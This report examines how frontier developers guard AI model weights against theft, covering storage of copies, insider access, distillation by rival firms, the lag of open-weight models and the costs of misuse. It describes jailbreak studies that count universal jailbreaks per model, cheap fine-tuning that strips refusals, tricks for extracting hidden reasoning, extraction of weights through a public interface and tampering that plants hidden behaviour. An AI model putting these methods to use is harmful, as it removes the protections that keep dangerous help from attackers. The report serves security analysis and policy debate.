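# Securing AI model weights against theft: standards and practice at frontier developers

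## What are model weights, and where are they kept?

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with a little code, make up a trained AI model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop them. Security specialists call this copying exfiltration, which means taking data out of a protected system without permission. Weight security, the set of measures against exfiltration, is mostly ordinary computer security, with some additions because the file is unusually large and valuable.

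### How training produces the weights

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to the next layer. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is noise. During training, the network repeatedly predicts something, such as the next word in a passage. The training software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

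According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and covers billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones.

A model's weights stop changing once training ends. The model then answers questions by doing arithmetic with these fixed values, so a copy works as well as the original. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers connect, which an engineer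 can memorize and a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. However, the weights do not include the developer's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train a model, so a copy is of limited help in building the successor.

### How large the file is

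A model's storage size is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A parameter is any learned number, and nearly all parameters are weights. One trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each, one terabyte at one byte, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Developers can use fewer bytes per parameter by rounding the numbers more coarsely, which saves memory but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

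Frontier developers seldom publish parameter counts, but with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the file size can be checked against the parameter count. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of its July 2026 model, gives 2.8 trillion parameters. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) reports that the weights use a four-bit format, or half a byte per parameter, so the file should be about 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The format also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 numbers, which would add roughly 0.09 terabytes, and developers commonly leave some parts of a network at higher precision, which probably explains the rest. At two bytes per parameter, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

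Files this large are hard to move over a network unnoticed, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender. But they are still easy to carry by hand, since a model like Kimi K3 fits on one portable drive.

### Where the copies sit

A developer always has more than one copy of the weights. They first exist in the memory of the training cluster, split across many chips because no single one can hold a frontier model. The training software regularly saves a snapshot, or checkpoint, so that the developer does not lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. Late checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. The developer's training engineers handle these copies. Some developers rent their clusters, in which case the owner's staff may handle them too.

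Infrastructure and security staff administer the storage that holds checkpoints and finished models. RAND urged developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. One of the standard ways to steal weights is to take a spare copy with weaker protection, which avoids the defenses around the main copy.

Researchers' access is harder to restrict, because they load trained models to fine-tune them (train them further on a narrower set of examples), test them for dangerous abilities or study their inner workings. The code they use is experimental and changes from week to week. Most of this work does not require reading out the full set of weights, as RAND points out, so a developer can let researchers use the model through software without giving them the file. Other employees also use the model, sometimes months before the public does. They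 send it requests much as a customer would, while a smaller group of engineers manages the servers that run it.

Serving a model to the public multiplies the copies of its weights, because each group of servers needs a complete set in working memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, contrasts training, which tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control, with serving, which spreads over rented chips, shared data centers and many locations. Serving also uses a finished version of the weights that stays the same across millions of requests. An attacker who fails at one site can therefore try to steal the same weights from another.

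Many of those sites belong to other companies. In *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka looked at the regions where Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models and inferred that copies of the weights sit in many data centers at all three companies. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on product listings. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections wherever it deploys its models, and declined to discuss particular partnerships. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), partners must run controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, penetration testing and approval steps for deploying a model.

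The last kind of site is the customer's own. A bank or defense ministry that will not send its data to an outside service may want the model on its own premises, where its own staff look after the machines. The developer then has to rely on the contract, the customer's competence and whatever protection the hardware gives.

The spread of copies makes it harder to define an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to a developer's systems who might misuse it or be coerced. Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic promises protection against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not against "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it. Habryka had thought that "insiders" meant only Anthropic's own people, with perhaps 50 to 100 in the sophisticated group. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the term also included people at the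 cloud companies. Habryka estimated that the promise would then not cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The staff member doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic had more insiders than its partners did. They disagreed partly about whether someone who can reach a machine has access to what is stored on it. Cloud companies design their systems to prevent such access, but the exchange did not settle how well those designs withstand someone who has physical control of the hardware.

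To break in, attackers without legitimate access most prize zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. More often, they use known but unpatched flaws or stolen passwords.

### Which safeguards a thief leaves behind

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, can be part of either. A thief who copies the weights gets the model and any safeguards built into it, but not the safeguards in the rest of the system.

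Some safeguards are in the weights. During post-training, developers teach a model to decline certain requests by changing the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned. A copy of the weights will therefore still refuse those requests at first.

Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's own machines. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic set up separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow class of material, initially on biological weapons. Slower, more powerful checks review conversations afterward for anything the first layer missed. Anthropic also vets the customers it exempts from some of the filters, and pays outsiders to report ways around them. A developer can also ban an account. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so a thief can run the model without them on outside machines for as long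 as a harmful project takes. Anthropic gives this loss of monitoring and safeguards as the reason for guarding the weights.

A model's trained refusals are copied along with its weights, but someone who wants to remove them can. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the refusals and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The evidence comes from open-weight models, on which anyone can try this. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on harmful examples, or training that undoes the earlier safety work, disabled the refusals. Anthropic says that if it released its model's weights, its own tests of resistance to misuse might be impossible to pass.

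If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, a thief who later tampers with the model has less dangerous knowledge to uncover. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defenses added after training. However, filtering may also remove some useful knowledge in the same field, and a thief who has the missing material can try to teach it to the model.

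### Theft, open release, misuse and tampering

In an open release, the developer chooses to let anyone download the weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that anyone could download, modify and fine-tune Kimi K3 and run it locally. Once a model is public, there is nothing left to steal, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. No one can recall weights once they circulate, whether they were released or stolen. But a developer that plans an open release can first test the model on the assumption that people will remove its safeguards. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025. It fine-tuned versions for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below the levels of dangerous ability it classes as high. A thief may take a model that its developer judged safe to offer only behind filters and monitoring.

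Weights meant for a limited group can also leak to the public. By 2024, RAND knew of one such leak of a leading model, or two on a looser count. It cited Meta in 2023 and Mistral, a French developer, in 2024, and neither leak could be undone.

Misuse through the developer's own service is a separate problem from weight theft. Someone phrases requests to get past the safeguards, or uses another person's account, but never gains access to the weights. The developer keeps the logs, can close the account, and can fix the filter for all users at once. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers, also happens through the service and doesn't involve taking the weights.

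Instead of stealing the weights, an intruder may tamper with them, or with the training that produces them, so that the model performs worse or behaves in a hidden way that the intruder can exploit. Much of the protection is the same, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption, access controls and version monitoring against both theft and alteration. A developer that keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved file can check the file against it to detect changes. This does not reveal theft because, as SecurityWeek observed, a thief can copy the weights without altering the original, so the owner may never find out. Fingerprints do not help against interference during training, when there is no approved version yet to compare with. A system that only limits outgoing data would miss both kinds of tampering.

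### Which models need guarding

Developers plan to guard some models more heavily than others. Most large developers set out their plans in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the protections the company will apply. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. RAND defines five classes of attacker and a level of security to match each, which gives developers a common scale for saying how strong that protection should be.

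A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing this threshold triggers the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's 2025 standard for protecting weights against most attackers, though not against the most capable states. Determining whether a model has crossed the threshold is difficult, and takes longer the closer the model comes to it. Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold, because its tests could no longer rule that out.

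## Why would theft of weights make misuse more likely?

Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model was dangerous. The reasoning behind that precaution has four premises:

1. Some models can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.
2. Developers rely on safeguards to prevent this.
3. A thief escapes the safeguards around the model and can train away those inside it.
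4. Nobody can recall a stolen copy.

If all four hold, a theft gives the thief, and anyone the thief shares the file with, a dangerous model without safeguards for good.

### What the models can do

The evidence for the first premise is better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks. In a second test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the best American systems completed 28.5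 steps on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results are close to what a thief could get from the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have already found criminal and state-linked attackers using AI in their operations.

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps novices build biological weapons, because that would mean letting them try, so they rely on indirect evidence. On the Virology Capabilities Test, frontier models outperform almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes evidence on practical work. Neither result shows that a novice could finish a weapon. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models give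 novices meaningful help, though the tests did not show that they do.

A pilot study by the organization Tech Against Terrorism, described in the article *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), tested skeptics' claim that the information models give is on the internet anyway. The testers compared each model's answers with the results of equivalent web searches. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including for making explosives. Counting a model on the basis of one such answer sets a low bar, but the testers used no tricks to get these answers.

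### Two supports for one safety claim

Until the spring of 2025, leading developers said that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Theft hardly mattered to that claim, since a stolen copy would lack them too. A 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes how this changed between May and August of that year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons.

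A company that says this can call its model safe only if extremists can neither misuse it through the service nor get hold of the weights. Companies cite filters that block dangerous answers as evidence of the first condition, and their security as evidence of the second. Both protections are needed, because even perfect filters would not stop someone from stealing the weights, nor would perfect security stop a customer who gets around the filters.

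The blog post ranks theft as a much larger and harder problem than misuse through the service, and one on which companies are further behind. Developers largely know how to prevent such misuse, and in the worst case they can stop offering the model widely. But how much a theft would add to the danger depends on how well the service's safeguards work.

### What it costs to get past the safeguards

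A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for four leading models.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester composed the other 500. The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it tested in three rounds, using 8 requests per field, then 24, then all 72. An attack had to succeed on half the requests to pass each of the first two rounds, and on at least three quarters to pass the last. If an attack passed all three rounds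 in a field, the team called it "universal" for that field. Someone using it could expect help with most of the questions that come up in a project.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
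| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound. So many attempts failed that any universal jailbreak of this kind must be rare, and finding one would probably cost at least that much. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

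Automated graders scored the answers for specific, relevant help but did not check whether it was correct. When people checked 600 of the answers, they found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true numbers of jailbreaks are probably higher.

The two models with no universal jailbreaks can still be broken. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong defenses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that testers at UK AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. According to Transformer, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although finding them was getting harder.

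An outsider who wants to misuse a well-defended model has to spend thousands of dollars or hours of expert time, and may have to start again when the developer fixes the vulnerability they used. UK AISI reports the vulnerabilities it finds to developers, which try to fix them. A stolen copy can be run without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot patch it.

The stronger a model's safeguards against misuse, the more theft generally adds to the risk. Someone who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 has little reason to steal it, except to avoid the developer's logs and account bans. Biology is a partial exception, because the expert attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in that field.

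### Once the weights are in hand

A thief still has to get past the refusals trained into the model. Most public evidence on how long these refusals last comes from open-weight models, but it should also apply to stolen models, since a thief can do the same things with the weights as someone who downloads an open model.

The evidence suggests that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study with FAR.AI in which researchers could get around the built-in protections of all 21 models they tried. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that a few dollars of paid fine-tuning was enough to strip the safety behavior from a closed commercial model, and that researchers spent less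 than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1%. Others have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Tech Against Terrorism included two stripped models in its pilot, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its harmful requests.

Some thieves might be able to misuse a model without removing its refusals. Across the pilot, around a third of the answers gave real help toward a weapon or a mass-casualty attack, although the testers asked each question only once and used no jailbreaks. The models complied with 42% of requests when the testers claimed to be doing research, against 17% when they stated a harmful purpose. Results varied by developer, and Claude was one of the two safest models, so someone who stole it would have more refusals to remove.

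Removing safeguards can also damage the model. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that stripped models sometimes perform worse than the originals, and that the effect on the largest models is uncertain. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that jailbroken frontier models keep their abilities, whereas earlier work had found a loss. But a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so that study provides little evidence about the damage from altering them.

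Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the best prospect for weakening the third premise. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) describes tamper-resistant models built this way. The method suits biology better than hacking, because the skills needed to attack software are mostly the programming skills that customers pay for. Chemistry is similarly difficult, because a model that can reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives.

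The fourth premise, that nobody can recall a stolen copy, is close to certain once the copy has spread. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own service, but no single operator controls weights that are in circulation. People already share versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, on the same public sites as the originals. If one criminal group held the only stolen copy, the police might seize it, though they could hardly be sure no others existed. How long the harm lasts also depends on how the model is used. A stolen model becomes less useful for cyberattacks as software makers fix the flaws it finds and newer models overtake it, but knowledge of how to grow a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way.

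### Criminals, terrorists and states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two dangers from advanced AI. AI systems skilled in hacking or virology could spread widely and make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and AI could upset the balance between great powers. Theft of weights by criminals or terrorists adds mainly to the first danger, and theft by a state adds mainly to the second.

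Criminals could use a stolen model for fraud and hacking, demand a ransom from the developer, or sell copies of the model or access to it. *Guardrails Under Test* raises the possibility of a frontier model with its safeguards removed running as a paid service from a country with lax enforcement, open to anyone with an account. A single theft could then let many people use the model who could not have stolen it themselves.

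Terrorists are probably the group least able to steal weights themselves and most likely to get them secondhand. Tech Against Terrorism has already recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, though the count does not show that those attacks would have failed without it. Some researchers argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, because they prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. *Guardrails Under Test* mostly agrees but argues that a model with its safeguards removed, running on private hardware, is such a tool, with no account, no logs and no provider to cut it off. This is convincing for small models, but a stolen frontier model is expensive and complicated to run, so it would suit terrorists only if somebody else ran it for them.

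States can employ their own biologists and hackers, so they have less to gain from a model's help with weapons than from its help with AI research.

### The lost-lead argument

A developer ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety, for instance by testing a model for a few more months before release. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier capabilities by 2028, and that this would be enormously advantageous. If China stole the leading model, the lead in that generation would end as soon as the copy was running.

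If a thief had stolen a model a few years ago, the developer's loss would have been temporary, because the thief would still have lacked the algorithmic secrets needed to build the next one. But a model that can do AI research could help the thief rediscover those secrets and build its successor. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew this distinction in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the theft of GPT-4 would matter little, but that it mattered whether companies could protect much stronger models later. According to the AI Lab Watch post, if a rival can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, the developer can't give safety much priority without risking being overtaken.

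In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (December 2026), Harjas argues that the United States should not let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against states. American developers justify their haste by the need to stay ahead of China, but security startups have broken into these companies within hours, and a state's hackers could do more. Harjas argues that by racing to build a superhuman automated researcher, the developers would therefore deliver it to China and use up the lead that was supposed to give them time to be cautious.

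The premise that a lead is worth little if a rival can copy it is right, but several steps in the argument are questionable. One of the break-ins that Harjas cites gave a startup control of two OpenAI employees' accounts, which falls far short of copying terabytes of weights. The incident is still a bad sign, because a state has far more time, money and people than a startup, but it does not show that a state would succeed in stealing the weights.

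A theft might also narrow the United States' lead over China without erasing it. An automated researcher is useful roughly in proportion to how many copies can run and how many experiments they can try, and both need chips. If the United States kept a large advantage in computing power, its developers would get more research out of the same model than China's would.

The conclusion that American developers should halt is the hardest part to defend, because Chinese developers would continue and the lead would shrink even if nothing were stolen. A halt makes sense if the American companies could become secure before their rivals caught up without theft, or if China agreed to stop as well. The AI Lab Watch post, which raises the same concern about theft by states, argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, on its own, partly because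 less careful competitors would rush ahead of it. Harjas avoids that problem among American companies by asking the government to restrain them all together, but the United States would still face it with China.

Governments have to help prevent theft if no company can do it alone. *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as their top priority. The paper's reason is that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle.

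### Would a thief be able to run the model, and would a state share it?

Stolen weights can be run only by people with the necessary machines and skill, which limits who can misuse them directly. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, along with engineers who can make the chips work together. Few individuals have such equipment at home. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since people without the equipment can use the model once someone who has it offers them access.

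The need for hardware to run a stolen model would probably stop a lone extremist who somehow obtained the weights. An organized criminal group could rent or buy the machines, and would need only a few, because planning an attack takes just one running copy of the model. A state could run the model easily but might lack the chips to run thousands of copies as automated researchers. The hardware requirement therefore weakens the lost-lead argument somewhat, but does little to reduce the worry about organized crime.

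The other objection is that a state that steals weights has good reason to guard them. It would lose its advantage if others had them too, and it would not want its own criminals or dissidents to have an unrestricted model. On this view, theft by a state would hardly increase misuse by terrorists. The AI Lab Watch post points out that the weights could still spread if the state sold them, published them or stored them carelessly, and says the companies avoid discussing this possibility. Their claims in 2025 were about extremists stealing the weights, not receiving them from someone more capable.

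Hacking tools provide a precedent. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the US National Security Agency, which had strong reasons to keep them secret. Within weeks the WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea, used one of them to disable computers around the world. A frontier model is harder to leak and to use than those tools, which were small files that anyone could run. But a state that used a stolen model widely would have to give more people access to it than to a hacking tool kept in reserve, and any of them could be the source of a second theft.

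## Can the same capabilities be had without stealing the weights?

The argument for guarding weights is weaker if people can get a similar model another way. A rival developer can train its own model on a frontier model's answers, or learn the frontier developer's training methods and use them. Others can wait for a company to publish the weights of an equally good model. All of this already happens, so the value of weight security depends on how much capability these routes provide and how long they take.

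### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student's developer collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, much as in pre-training. Some developers also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards.

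The most valuable outputs include the reasoning that the teacher model writes out before it answers. The student model can learn a reusable method from this reasoning, rather than just the right answer in one case. Leading developers therefore hide the raw reasoning or show customers only a summary, and rivals try to trick the models into revealing it.

Distillation is a standard technique. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series. The dispute is about developers who distill another company's model without permission.

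Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that the reasoning gains from distillation spread to other subjects. A distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. The original model's safeguards do not transfer to it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation look dangerous, but the finding about reasoning is plausible, since better reasoning helps with almost any task.

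Distillation still gives a rival less than theft would. The rival needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it, and that model learns only what the prompts bring out of the original. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Distillation could explain this if distilled models copy the tested skills better than other skills, though there could be other reasons.

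A model's safeguards also limit what a rival can extract through distillation. Anthropic describes how the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, tried to distill the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5. The model's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which it judged less well protected. Someone with Fable's weights could have run the model without the filters around it.

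Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies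 calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The agencies listed which models each company had targeted and for which skills. They said MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They said signs of distillation include groups of accounts with similar payment details, as many as millions of queries on a single topic, and resellers that hide who is sending the queries.

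These charges are specific, but outsiders can't check them without the American companies' logs. The agencies' claim that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" is less well supported. SecureWorld notes that they offered it as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies, five of which are also in the advisory. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic counted 23 million for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days. The two accounts only partly corroborate each other, because the agencies drew on disclosures from AI companies.

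The agencies said that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of that training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and pre-training alone takes weeks or months. Anthropic's own account of Moonshot's campaign mentions its Opus models but not Fable.

China rejected the accusations. Its foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Distillation is common, as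 the American agencies agree, but that does not answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts and broke the terms of service. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it while they sell a model to the public. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. The agencies suggested that developers quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that customers whom a developer wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

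### How far open-weight models lag

To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model, find the closed model that first performed about as well, and count the months between them. The newest figure is in *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The two government institutes that tested Kimi K3 have also measured the lag. Britain's AISI did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American institute, CAISI, did so in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

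| Measured by | Date (2026) | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

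Other measures give quite different answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). But UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind them at hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. Doubling Epoch AI's four months gives eight, which is also CAISI's figure. The private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them at full strength.

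Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in cyber abilities, and the general gap may be somewhat longer. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers can download something similar. A model that is months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found that, for roughly $1,000 per attack, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

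There is no comparable figure for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The gap matters because open models may have weaker safeguards in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

Weight security protects any one model's abilities for about six months, but the benefit renews with each new model. As long as the frontier keeps moving and the weights stay secret, people who rely on open models remain about six months behind. A thief who could copy each new model would avoid that delay.

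The lag also depends partly on distillation, and would probably grow if American developers got better at preventing it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI may be starting to speed up AI research.

### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to guard

Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a better training method improves every model a developer builds afterward. If a company discovers how to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a rival that learns the method gains as much as if it had doubled its supply of chips. Two such discoveries would be equivalent to quadrupling it. These methods are especially attractive to Chinese developers because the United States restricts their access to the best chips. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American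 companies needed to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately.

The secrets are also much easier to take. An important idea about training may take a few sentences to explain. A limit on outgoing data might catch a file as large as the weights, but it won't stop someone from describing the idea over dinner. Researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs, and they still know them when they move to a competitor. A company can tell each team only what that team needs to know, but researchers who can't discuss their work make slower progress.

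Some leaks are crimes. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Many other leaks probably never come to light, because an employer can hardly tell whether a former researcher is using the company's secrets or their own ideas.

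Rivals can also use a developer's models to help train their own. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to research model architecture and build practice tasks for training its own models. This may help Alibaba's engineers work out equivalents of Anthropic's secrets, though it doesn't give them the secrets themselves.

Still, algorithmic secrets are less immediately useful than weights. A rival has to understand the method, make it work on its own machines and spend months training a model. Some of the skill, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, comes mostly from practice. A secret also loses its value when others publish or rediscover the idea. Criminals and terrorists lack the chips to train a frontier model, so they have no use for training methods.

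### Recovering weights through the public interface

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of weights from two small OpenAI models through their public interface, for less than $20 in queries. They estimated that doing the same to the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

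The method relied on the simple arithmetic of the final layer and does not work on the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights, so it was never a practical way to copy a whole model.

More recent leaks through the interface have mattered mainly for distillation. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security firm Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. A rival might have used the flaw to make distillation cheaper.

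### What weight security still protects

Weight security mostly delays criminals and terrorists. If they can't get a stolen model, they can wait roughly half a year and download an open one that is about as good at hacking. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix their software. It helps less in biology, where comparable fixes don't exist. If a company publishes a model that can guide a novice to a biological weapon, keeping similar models secret will no longer prevent that harm. Weight security would then protect only against the additional harm that stronger models make possible.

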